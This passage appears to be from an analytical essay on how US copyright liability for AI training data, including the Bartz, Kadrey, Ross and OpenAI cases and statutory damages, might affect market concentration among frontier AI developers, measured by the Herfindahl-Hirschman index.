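# How legal liability for training data changes market concentration in frontier AI

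## The legal exposure over training data and how concentration is measured

An AI model derives its parameters from training data, which consists of text, images, sound, video and code. Copyright protects much of this material, and developers have copied a great deal of it without permission. In *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, Dorrell counts more than 50 infringement cases against technology firms in the United States alone, over books, journalism, music, photography and other work. Data liability is a developer's legal exposure for how it obtained or copied its training data, and is separate from liability for harm that the finished model causes.

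The sums at stake are large enough to affect which companies can stay in the business. This raises the question of whether data liability concentrates frontier development (the training of general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day) in a few rich companies, and whether that concentration would make advanced AI safer or more dangerous. Useful answers depend on which acts create liability, how much a developer might owe, and how concentration is measured.

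### Where the copying happens

A developer first acquires the works by scraping web pages, licensing an archive, buying and scanning printed books, or downloading files from a shadow library, an online collection of pirated books and papers. It then stores the files, sometimes for years and for purposes other than training. Training makes further copies, since the software cuts each text into small units and runs them through the model, adjusting the model's parameters to predict the text a little better. The trained model is a set of numbers rather than an archive, although it can memorise passages.

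The finished model occasionally produces output that reproduces a protected work. Many chat products also fetch web pages when a user asks a question and use them to answer it. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), involves copying that is separate from training.

Lawyers disagree about each of these steps. For acquisition, they dispute whether downloading from a pirate site is a separate wrong or only part of the background to training. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026) takes the second view in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, arguing that downloading is not a separate use and that the source of the files matters only so far as it bears on harm to the market. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, wants knowing use of pirated material to weigh heavily against the developer. A lot of money is at stake, because a court that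 treats acquisition separately can hold a developer liable for piracy while approving everything it did afterwards.

The dispute over output is about how often ChatGPT reproduces text verbatim. OpenAI told a New York court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This evidence comes from a party to the case, but it does not contradict *The New York Times*'s showing that ChatGPT can repeat its articles almost word for word under particular conditions, since copying can be rare in ordinary use and still possible for someone who tries to produce it. Sag argues that judges should look at outputs under realistic conditions, which favours OpenAI. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell whom Dorrell interviewed, thinks the near-verbatim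 articles give the newspaper a stronger case than many other plaintiffs have had.

A developer can reduce most of these risks by buying the books it uses, filtering its outputs or no longer fetching pages. But if training itself infringes, even a developer that paid for every copy is liable, and it can avoid liability only by getting a licence or leaving the work out.

### The fair use defence

Developers mostly answer these claims with fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors, none of which is decisive alone.

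The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. A judge asks whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", which roughly means that it does something new with the work instead of serving its original purpose. The second is the nature of the work, since novels get more protection than factual writing. The third is how much of the work the user took. The fourth is the effect of the use on the market for the work.

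In AI cases, the parties argue mostly about the first and fourth factors. Developers copy whole works, so the third factor does little to help them unless a judge accepts that their purpose required it. On the first factor, the purpose of the use, developers argue that a model analyses patterns in language and does not republish the works it was trained on. The Copyright Alliance denies that this is transformative and argues that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* undercut the older rulings developers rely on.

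Copyright owners have more than one theory of market harm. The simplest is substitution, where a reader gets the work, or a substitute for it, from the model instead of buying it. Another is the lost licence fee. The Copyright Alliance says that a robust market in training licences already exists and that unlicensed copying therefore deprives owners of income. Sag replies that owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, that a licence bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit proves little about any wider market, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. A developer that signs licences to reduce its legal risk also supplies evidence that a licensing market exists, which the next plaintiff can use against a developer that has signed none.

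Market dilution is the newest and most far-reaching theory. It holds that AI output harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if the output copies none of the authors' own. Two judges of the same federal court in California took opposite views of it in June 2025.

### Bartz and Kadrey

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models for training on pirated copies of their books. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, but that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books to a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). He compared the model to an aspiring writer who studies books to "turn a hard corner and create something different". He dismissed the market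 objection, likening it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write might produce an explosion of books.

The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude's output copied their work, so Alsup did not rule on output. No higher court reviewed his distinction between training and the library, because Anthropic settled before trial.

The developer also won in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but much more narrowly. Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's training transformative but devoted much of his opinion to market harm, the fourth fair use factor. He rejected the schoolchildren comparison because a model lets one person produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. He expected that this market dilution would often let plaintiffs "decisively win the fourth factor", and with it the case. Meta won because the plaintiffs had brought hardly any evidence of dilution. Chhabria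 said explicitly that he was ruling only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments", not that Meta's training was lawful.

It is unclear how widely courts will accept this theory. The Copyright Alliance said that Chhabria had "basically provided a roadmap" for later plaintiffs. Andres Guadamuz, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, told Dorrell that copyright does not exist to shield creators from competition, and he expects market harm to remain a marginal issue in future cases. Sag objects that individual rights are a poor fit for a speculative collective harm. The objection has some force, because any one novel adds almost nothing to a model's ability to flood the market for novels, and its author would face much the same competition if the developer had left that book out. Sag concedes that indirect substitution might count in the right circumstances.

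A developer's exposure depends on which approach courts follow. Under Alsup's, a developer can train safely if it buys its copies, but under Chhabria's, buying them doesn't protect it, and the result depends on sales evidence that will vary between industries and even genres. Both rulings came from trial judges, so neither binds any other court.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training did so on 29 September 2026, in a case about a legal search engine rather than a chatbot. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built the search engine to compete with Westlaw, the established legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write "headnotes", which are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. According to the ABA Journal, Westlaw had refused to license them to Ross because Ross was a competitor.

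Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes and graded the passages from great to irrelevant. Ross trained its system on the memos to match questions with the passages that answer them. The system showed users only passages from public court opinions, never the headnotes. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, nonetheless held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of 2,243 of them was not fair use.

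Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through the court's fair use reasoning factor by factor. On the purpose of the use, Ross argued that training on headnotes differed from showing them to lawyers. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but both companies used the headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, which made Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". The second factor slightly favored Ross because headnotes are published and largely factual.

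Ross argued that the amount it took was tiny, at 0.08 percent of Westlaw's roughly 28 million headnotes. That percentage fits the 21,787 headnotes over which Thomson Reuters sued; the 2,243 in the ruling are less than 0.01 percent. The judges were not persuaded, because Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions and had used the headnotes for convenience. They were harder on Ross here than the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had been. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that he had decided both the second and third factors in Ross's favor. The fourth factor went to Thomson Reuters because Ross had set out to build a substitute for Westlaw and some law firms had already switched.

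Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was not generative because it created no new expression. The court "went out of its way" to make this clear, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in the generative cases almost at once. Its treatment of purpose is the part most likely to be applied there. If putting a model between the copy and the product does not change the purpose of the copying, then a developer whose product competes directly with its sources has a weak defense, whatever happens inside the model. The argument is weaker against a general-purpose model, which has many uses unlike those of any one source, but a news publisher can argue that answering questions about the news serves the same purpose as its articles.

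The ruling does not bind the federal courts in New York or California, where the main generative AI cases are. It left the rest of the headnotes for trial. Ross had closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

### What a developer could owe

A copyright owner who proves infringement in the United States can ask for statutory damages instead of proving an actual loss. The court then sets an amount for each infringed work, from $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Each work counts once however many times it was copied, so a developer that trains five models on one novel owes a single award for it.

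The $750 minimum per book is the same whatever the size of the defendant. A start-up and a large company that each copied a million eligible books would both owe at least $750 million. This uniform minimum connects copyright damages to market concentration more than the headline totals do.

| | Works | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books in the *Bartz* settlement | 482,000 | $361.5 million | $14.5 billion | $72.3 billion |
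| Works that publishers assert against OpenAI | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $324 billion | $1.62 trillion |

Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and owners have claimed about 91 percent of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). It comes to about $3,100 a book, usually rounded to $3,000. That is about four times the statutory minimum and 2 percent of the maximum for wilful infringement.

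Some authors objected that the amount was too small. Martínez-Olguín replied that their complaints were "not grounded in a realistic assessment" of the risks and rewards of a trial. She also cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to just over $101 million. The settlement resolves claims over past copying but does not license future training. Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing Anthropic separately.

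Reuters reported that Anthropic might have faced damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars at trial. The books in the settlement could not have produced that sum, as the table shows. Even at $150,000 per work, damages of $200 billion would require more than 1.3 million works, so the estimate must include many more of the 7 million pirated files. But the number of files is a poor guide to liability, because some are duplicates and US law generally denies statutory damages for a work whose owner had not registered it before the infringement began.

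The second row of the table needs even more caution. The figure of 10.8 million works comes from Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, and is what the news publishers assert, not what a court has accepted. The $8.1 billion "minimum" applies only if OpenAI loses on fair use and every listed work qualifies. If OpenAI wins on fair use, the figure for training is zero. The statute also counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, so a defendant could argue for counting newspaper issues instead of articles, which alone could shrink the count many times over.

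The upper figure, $1.62 trillion, would require a finding of wilfulness and the maximum award for every article. A developer with a respectable fair use argument, and two trial judges' support for its position on training, has a decent argument that any infringement was not wilful. An award that large would also far exceed any plausible loss to the publishers, and a defendant could challenge it as unconstitutionally excessive.

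Applying the *Bartz* price instead gives roughly $34 billion. This isn't a forecast either, because Anthropic paid that price for whole books from pirate sites, after a judge had ruled against it on the library, and short news articles might fetch much less. The range shows how little a developer or its investors can know in advance about the size of the bill.

### The OpenAI litigation

The case most likely to narrow that range is *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. It began as separate suits, including one by the Authors Guild in September 2023 and one by *The New York Times* against OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 the federal courts combined a dozen cases and sent them to Stein. In September 2026 the parties asked him for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on points where no material fact is in dispute.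 Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, describes the motions as still pending on 11 November, and no report of a ruling had appeared by early December.

The publishers want Stein to reject the fair use defence for RAG as well as for training. They also deny that putting articles online gave OpenAI an implied licence to use them (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). OpenAI maintains that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was transformative.

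On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and organisations outside the case. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the Justice Department has separately backed the fair use defence. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither party. It thinks training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. A ruling along those lines is quite possible, and would leave OpenAI with a liability that grows with the use of its product instead of one that arises from building the model.

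According to OpenAI, Stein narrowed some of the claims in two earlier orders. The side that loses on fair use can appeal to the Second Circuit, which does not have to defer to the Third Circuit's decision in *Ross*. The legal uncertainty could therefore last well beyond his ruling.

### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

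HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, squaring and adding the shares gives 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of *n* equal firms scores 10,000 divided by *n*, so a score of 3,000 is equivalent to about three and a third equal firms. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

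The HHI can rise whether data liability favours the largest firm or destroys it, so one has to look at which firms left. If a lawsuit ruins the firm with 10 percent and its customers move to the other three in proportion to their size, the HHI rises to about 3,580. If the suit ruins the market leader instead and its customers likewise move to the remaining firms, the HHI rises to about 3,890.

Deterred entry is even harder to detect. If a fifth firm entered the same market and took 10 percent, drawing on the four incumbents in proportion, the HHI would fall from 3,000 to 2,530. If the threat of damages keeps that firm out, the index stays at 3,000. An entry barrier, meaning a cost that a newcomer must bear and established firms have already met or can bear more easily, can thus keep a market concentrated without changing the index. Any test of whether data liability concentrates the industry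 needs some estimate of who would have entered without it.

The answer also depends on which market one measures. Most companies that sell AI products do not train frontier models. The maker of a legal assistant or a customer service tool can pay a frontier developer for access to its model, or run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Such a company does not copy works for training, though it may still face claims over its product's output or the pages the product fetches. A market of a hundred application companies with equal shares would have an HHI of 100. If they all rented their models from the same three suppliers, each with an equal share, the supplier market would have an HHI of 3,333.

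Competition in applications is not evidence of competition in frontier training. For safety, the most important measure is how many organisations can train a frontier model. Revenue shares are only a rough guide to that number, since a laboratory can train a very capable model and sell little or nothing. The difference between applications and frontier training also limits what we can learn from *Ross*. Ross was an application company that trained its own system at a time when it could not rent a capable general-purpose model. A similar start-up today could rent one and might never need to copy a headnote.

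## The view that liability entrenches the largest developers

In *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, Carrier and Slater (2025) expect copyright suits over AI to strengthen large technology companies, though some critics of those companies welcome the suits as a way to weaken them. Michael Carrier is a professor of antitrust and intellectual property law at Rutgers who has also studied digital music after Napster. Derek Slater is a policy consultant who worked on Google's public policy team from 2007 to 2022. Google would save a lot of money if courts accepted their conclusion.

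Carrier and Slater start from US cases that protected newcomers by limiting copyright. Courts let cable systems carry broadcasters' signals and let manufacturers sell video recorders over the film industry's objections. They also let a software company, Connectix, copy Sony's code to work out how to run PlayStation games on ordinary computers. Carrier and Slater want courts to treat AI training the same way. They argue that if training needs a licence, the companies with the most money and data will "pull up the ladder behind them".

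### The cost of clearing rights

Copyright attaches to a work automatically, and no official registry lists every work and its owner. A developer that wanted permission for everything in its training data would first have to trace the owners. This is difficult online because web pages move or disappear, and comments on Reddit or a local newspaper's site belong to the people who wrote them. Most books still in copyright are out of print, and their owners rarely manage the rights. Even when a developer finds a book's author and publisher, it may be unclear from their contract which of them can license the book for AI training.

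The cost of tracing copyright owners and agreeing terms with them is largely fixed, meaning that it does not grow with the developer's sales. The law professors Lemley and Noti-Victor estimate that a language model might train on billions or even tens of billions of works. If this process cost $1 per work, a developer using five billion works would spend $5 billion before it paid any owner a fee. That is a tenth of a year's sales for a company that sells $50 billion a year, and ten years' sales for one that sells $500 million a year.

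No developer would spend $1 to clear the rights to a work worth less than $1 to it. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, Sag puts the value of adding any single book or post at approximately zero. The economist Joshua Gans likewise concludes that transaction costs rule out negotiation between copyright owners and AI providers, and his *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) models the alternatives.

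Developers can still make deals with large copyright owners, because negotiating with one magazine group is easier than with tens of thousands of authors. But Sag thinks large owners have too little text. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which are small units of text. *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write that many, and its text would lack the variety that a general-purpose model needs.

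The obvious remedy is a collective licence, which one body grants on behalf of many owners. ASCAP licenses performances of music in the United States this way. It knows which songs people play, pays accordingly, and sends nothing to an owner who is due less than $1. Nobody can yet trace which works shaped a model's answer, so Sag expects that a similar body for AI would have to divide its income equally. Carrier and Slater's figures suggest that the shares might be small. Stability AI, which sells an image generator, was worth about $1 billion when it became prominent and had trained on more than 2 billion images. Dividing the company's entire value among the artists would have yielded at most 50 cents an image.

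If Sag is right, though, the usual entrenchment argument needs changing. A licence that nobody can assemble does not favour rich developers over poor ones, since neither can buy it. The largest companies would benefit only if they had enough data of their own, or could train without permission and survive the lawsuits.

### Data the incumbents already hold

Google and Meta have a lot of data of their own. Carrier and Slater point out that the companies' standard terms of service let them train on what users post, and that YouTube, Facebook and Instagram each have more than a billion users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects a licensing requirement to limit competition to companies that have such a collection or can pay for access to one. A newcomer would struggle to buy an equivalent. Reddit sells access to its users' discussions, but Sag notes that there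 are few similar sellers that the largest cloud companies don't already own.

It's less clear how far this data can replace other training data. Users can give YouTube rights only in what they own, so a fan who uploads a film clip can't give YouTube the studio's rights to it. Posts are also a poor substitute for books. Meta had the posts of billions of users and still trained on books from shadow libraries, which is why it was sued in *Kadrey*. The advantage is probably greater in video, where YouTube has few rivals.

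Carrier and Slater argue that if courts forbid developers to use shadow libraries, each developer will have to scan millions of books for itself before entering the market. Google has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books. Only the largest technology companies could afford to do the same, and the research libraries that lent books to Google might not help anyone else. Authors would gain little, because a developer could buy a single copy of each book, often second-hand.

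Even on their own figures, the barrier looks lower than they suggest. Hundreds of millions of dollars for 40 million books is between $5 and $25 a book. At those rates, scanning as many books as the *Bartz* settlement covers would cost $2.4 million to $12 million, and scanning 7 million would cost $35 million to $175 million. A newcomer would also have to buy the books if libraries refused to lend them. These costs would exclude a university laboratory or a small start-up, but they would be much less of an obstacle to a company that could already afford the computers to train a frontier model.

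OpenAI's lawyers have also undercut the claim. In a brief of 4 September 2026 asking for summary judgment against the book authors, OpenAI (2026) argued that it could have obtained the same books from libraries, as Google did, or from booksellers. It wanted to show that downloading pirated copies had not reduced the authors' sales. Carrier and Slater could answer that OpenAI is the kind of company that can afford to get books from libraries or booksellers.

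Google's scans may not be legally safe to train on either. In 2015 the Second Circuit approved the scanning project, but it separately considered the search function, the short extracts shown to users and the copies given to libraries, and did not rule on training a language model. Google has a valuable head start if courts decide that training on lawfully acquired books is fair use but downloading pirated ones is not. If they decide that training itself needs a licence, Google would need one even though it owns the scans. Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that publishers have already sued Google over its Gemini models and Meta over Llama.

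### Training before the rules tightened

The first companies trained their early models without paying for most of the data, then used those models to win customers and investors. If courts require licences, a developer that starts afterwards will have to pay for data before it has any sales. Lemley and Noti-Victor think the early developers are making such a ruling more likely by signing licensing deals now.

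Each licensing deal adds to the evidence that a licensing market exists, which weakens the fair use defence for every developer. An established company might accept an avoidable cost if it hurts its rivals more. Lemley and Noti-Victor call this "anticompetitive acquiescence". In their example from music, the established streaming services paid a disputed royalty for almost a decade without objecting, and Congress then made it compulsory for everyone.

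They concede that the motive for these deals is hard to infer, because a company may simply want to settle an uncertain legal question. Developers may also be buying something other than copyright permission. Sag points out that Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts and could not sue over them, so Google and OpenAI seem to be paying Reddit mainly for access. In reply, ProMarket's *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* (2026) disputes the theory on the evidence. Lemley also has a professional interest in the outcome, since he represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the pending cases.

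The early developers also face liability for the copying they did, over which owners are now suing. Anthropic has already paid $1.5 billion for part of its copying. A newcomer that buys its data avoids this liability. Lemley and Noti-Victor themselves call the suits an "existential threat" and say that developers who lose the right to train on protected works would probably have to discard their models and start again. The early developers would then keep their money, staff and customers, but would lose much of the technical lead they gained from free data. Their advantage is most secure if courts tighten the rules for future training and leave existing models alone.

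### Oligopoly on both sides of the market

The idea that stronger copyright helps large technology companies predates the current lawsuits over AI training data. In *Copyright's Techno-Pessimist Creep* (2021), Xiyin Tang, a law professor at UCLA, made the case about music streaming and video platforms. Tang was responding to a European law that makes platforms liable for what users upload unless they obtain licences. Supporters saw the law as a check on companies such as Google, but Tang predicted a "bilateral oligopoly", in which a few large copyright owners sell licences to a few large buyers.

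Tang argues that some buyers can cover losses on music with money from their other businesses. Amazon can lose money on music if it attracts subscribers to Prime, and Apple can do the same to sell iPhones. A company that sells only music has no other business to cover the loss. Spotify, for example, paid about $3 billion in royalties out of $4.1 billion in revenue and reported an operating loss of $378 million, after more than a decade in business. Smaller services did worse. Live365, an internet radio company, shut down because of higher royalties.

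Compliance costs also favor the largest developers. YouTube spent about $100 million developing Content ID, its system for detecting protected material. The European law has lighter rules for services that are less than three years old and earn under €10 million a year, but Tang worries that a company that has just outgrown those rules could face costs many times its revenue.

On the sellers' side, Tang argues that a few record labels, studios and publishers own most of the valuable rights, so more expensive licences mainly enrich them. AI licensing provides some support for this. Christian Peukert observes in ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) that only the largest rights owners can negotiate directly with AI companies. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* describes individual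 deals as out of reach for the vast majority of publishers.

But concentration among data sellers doesn't necessarily cause concentration among the developers who buy from them. A publisher can license the same archive to twenty developers at almost no extra cost, and it earns more by doing so. Small developers are shut out if they can't afford a license, or if the owner refuses to sell because it competes with them. Westlaw refused Ross for that reason. EFF's other example is Getty Images, which sued over the image generator Stable Diffusion and soon afterwards introduced a generator trained on its own library.

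Spotify's later history also weakens Tang's example, because expensive licences did not keep the company out of the market. According to a 2026 EFF article, Spotify is now worth $100 billion, although it gave the major record labels a combined 18 percent stake, which left its founders and investors with a smaller share.

Tang's mechanism implies that high data costs could strengthen technology conglomerates against specialist AI laboratories, as well as strengthening both against newcomers. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are best placed to use their other businesses to subsidise licences. OpenAI and Anthropic are also large AI developers, but, like Spotify, they are less able to do this.

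### The Justice Department's statement of interest

The US government made a version of this argument to Judge Stein on 1 September 2026, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). A statement of interest resembles an amicus brief, but the government can file one without permission. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) says the filing appears to be the government's first intervention in the AI training cases.

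Most of the filing is about why training is transformative, and only one paragraph is about competition. In it, the department's lawyers warn that a ruling against fair use would reduce competition, since perhaps only the biggest technology companies could afford the licences. They argue that the fees would be a barrier to entry and give those companies an oligopoly on training language models. The fees would also go disproportionately to established media companies, which own the most text, and function "primarily as large subsidies" for them. The lawyers contrast this with a future in which small publishers use AI to compete, for instance by generating an illustration instead of hiring a photographer.

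The paragraph gives no estimate of the licences' cost and no example of a developer they would exclude. In a footnote, the lawyers say the government "takes no position" on whether licensing is financially or practically feasible, and mention the number of works, developers' potential liability and the difficulty of coordination. This leaves a gap in the argument, because an oligopoly of licensed developers can exist only if some developers can obtain the licences.

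In the same footnote, the lawyers say that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property law. That may well be true, but those competitors would also limit the market power of any American oligopoly. The lawyers add that publishers can sell access to paywalled or real-time material whether or not training is fair use. Rich developers would therefore keep some advantage in data even if OpenAI won outright, so liability accounts for only part of the gap.

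Sag broadly agrees with the filing, including its rejection of market dilution. He thinks the department should have explained that licensing works for millions of rights, as ASCAP shows, but not for billions. That explanation would have filled the gap in the footnote, but the department would have had to give up the simple claim that the largest companies could pay.

Sag also finds the department's separation of training from output "a little bit too categorical". His example is a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them. A court could hardly ignore those imitations when judging the copying that made them possible. If courts follow Sag, a developer will need good output filters to defend its training as well as its product, which could be another fixed cost, like Content ID. Sag would be surprised to see a court cite the warnings about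 competition and national security as its reason for a ruling, though he thinks they might influence one "below the surface".

### The developers' own use of the argument

The companies facing these suits make much the same argument. In comments to the US Copyright Office in October 2023, Microsoft (2023) and its subsidiary GitHub opposed any requirement to obtain consent for training on accessible works. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Copyright Licensing and Human Advancement* (2024) quotes their warning that licensing would impede start-ups, "leaving AI development to a small set of companies". In its September brief, OpenAI argues mainly that transaction costs would "vastly exceed" the benefit of any individual work or even of groups of works. According to Rijo, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs the following month, including briefs from Gans and the venture capital firm Khosla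 Ventures.

Microsoft would almost certainly be one of the few companies it described, so its opposition to a rule that would supposedly protect it is some reason to doubt that the protection is worth much. This is weak evidence, however, because a company facing a very large bill for past copying would oppose liability even if it also kept out some future rivals.

### What the view requires

Liability can entrench the largest developers only if data is a large part of the cost of entry. If a new frontier developer needs $10 billion for computing and staff, another $200 million for data adds 2 percent and will seldom change an investor's mind. Another $10 billion for data would double the cost. Carrier and Slater acknowledge that data is only one of many considerations in competition policy for AI, but neither they nor the department's lawyers compare its cost with that of the others.

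For liability to entrench the largest developers, the burden must also fall more heavily on newcomers than on established companies. Fixed clearance costs meet this condition, and so does a licensing requirement that some incumbents can partly avoid by using their own data. But damages for past copying fall on the companies that did the copying.

For liability to entrench the largest developers, newcomers must also lack a cheap substitute for the data they cannot afford. Lemley and Noti-Victor think newcomers have none. They consider it impractical to train a language model only on works from before 1929 and the few modern works in the public domain. They also think Common Corpus, a dataset of public domain and open material, does not work well across all subjects. Scanning second-hand books is a substitute only where courts accept that training on them is fair use.

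## The view that liability does not entrench them, or holds them in check

Some opponents of the entrenchment argument think data is too plentiful for its price to decide who enters the market. Others think free copying favours the largest developers, so liability would restrain them. A third, practical answer is to train only on works that anyone may use. Any one of these claims could be true without the others, and they partly conflict. If developers can easily train on free and lawful text, liability keeps nobody out, but it also costs the largest developers little once they have paid for past copying.

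### Whether data is scarce

Abbott and Marar (2025), both of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argue in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that data is no obstacle to new developers. They were responding to competition authorities rather than copyright owners. The authorities feared that companies with large stores of user data would corner the generative AI market. Abbott and Marar reply that a new developer can scrape the web, download open datasets, buy from data brokers or license works from their owners, who have good reason to sell to small firms as well as large ones.

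They define an entry barrier narrowly, as a cost that keeps firms out in a way that harms consumers more than the proposed remedy would. Under this definition, the price of data is an ordinary capital cost, which investors will cover if the business looks promising. But this holds only where capital markets work efficiently and "without high levels of uncertainty". Data liability hardly meets that condition, since the possible bill in the OpenAI case ranges from nothing to more than a trillion dollars.

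The main evidence for this view is that companies kept entering the market. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a commanding lead in September 2023, but 16 laboratories had produced models that surpassed it by November 2024. Google has far more user data than OpenAI, yet in January 2025 it had only 13.5 percent of the chatbot market, behind ChatGPT with 59.5 percent and Microsoft's Copilot with 14.3 percent.

This is good evidence that a large store of user data does not determine which company leads the market, but weaker evidence that the market is competitive. Those three shares alone give an HHI of about 3,900, more than twice the level at which US regulators call a market highly concentrated. Copilot also ran on OpenAI's models, and counting it with ChatGPT raises the figure to about 5,600.

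All of this entry happened while developers were copying without permission. The open datasets that Abbott and Marar mention include LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion image-caption pairs, and the Pile, with 825 gigabytes of text. Anyone could download these datasets, whether or not the copyright owners had agreed. *AI needs better data than the law allows* (Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert, 2025) found that fewer than 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-5B were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. The Pile has faced copyright takedowns, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025). If courts forbid unlicensed copying, much of this open data will become unusable, and newcomers will depend more on data they have to pay for.

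Abbott and Marar would probably not welcome that. They argue elsewhere that giving people property rights in their user data would raise costs and hurt small rivals most, as they believe European privacy law did. The same reasoning applies to a licensing requirement. Although they think data is plentiful, their argument puts them close to Carrier and Slater on the effects of liability.

### Data bills and developers' budgets

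Developers have paid for so little of their training data that their past spending is a poor guide to what data would cost under a stricter rule. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote training text, even at low wage rates, would cost billions of dollars. Comparing possible bills with a developer's total funds, which must also cover computers and staff, is more useful.

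Abbott and Marar list how much several independent developers had raised by March 2024. The table compares those sums with the cost of scanning 7 million books and with the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement. The scanning cost assumes $5 to $25 per book, the range implied by Carrier and Slater's figures for Google's project.

| Developer | Raised by March 2024 | Scanning 7 million books, as a share | $1.5 billion, as a share |
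|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5 billion | 0.7–3.5% | 30% |
| Aleph Alpha | $641 million | 5–27% | 234% |
| Mistral AI | $553 million | 6–32% | 271% |
| Cohere | $435 million | 8–40% | 345% |
| AI21 Labs | $321 million | 11–55% | 467% |

Scanning would have been a minor expense for Anthropic and a serious but mostly bearable one for the others. A $1.5 billion bill would have exceeded the total raised by any of the other four. A newcomer that never downloads pirated books would not face that bill, but the example shows how a sum that one company can survive could put another out of business.

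The leading developers now work on a larger scale. Microsoft alone had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI by the end of 2024. About 11 percent of that would cover $1.5 billion, and 58 percent would cover the $8.1 billion statutory minimum based on the publishers' count of works. Data is therefore a small part of the cost of entry if a developer only has to buy copies, but could be one of the largest if it has to pay to train on the works. Abbott and Marar are right about the cost of buying copies, but their evidence does not cover the cost of paying for training use.

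They also expect developers to need less data. Adding data helps less as a dataset grows, and a small, well-chosen dataset can serve a specialised model better than a large one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, matched leading models at a much lower training cost. Developers can also generate synthetic data with existing models, although relying on it too heavily makes a model worse. Synthetic data may also carry legal risk. Kandpal and colleagues left it out of their dataset because it is unsettled whether anyone can freely license text produced by a model trained on unlicensed works.

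A company can also reduce its need for data by starting from someone else's open-weight model. Lim's *Polyphonic AI Regulation* gives the example of the Chinese company 01.AI, which gave up developing its own models and began customising DeepSeek's. That left one fewer company training models. Lim also notes that many open models are trained on data that dominant firms curate or host, so the companies that build on them still depend on those firms.

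### Whether free copying favours the giants

One can accept that data matters and still think that liability would restrain the largest developers. If every developer may copy the same works for free, those works give none of them an advantage, and the profit goes to companies that have what is still scarce, mainly computing power and customers.

Suppose a news archive makes a chatbot worth an extra $1 a year to each user, and AI companies use the archive without paying the publisher. Abbott and Marar cite a figure of about 566 million ChatGPT users in December 2024. The archive would be worth $566 million a year to OpenAI, but only $5 million to a start-up with 5 million users. Liability would recover part of this windfall, which goes mostly to the largest companies.

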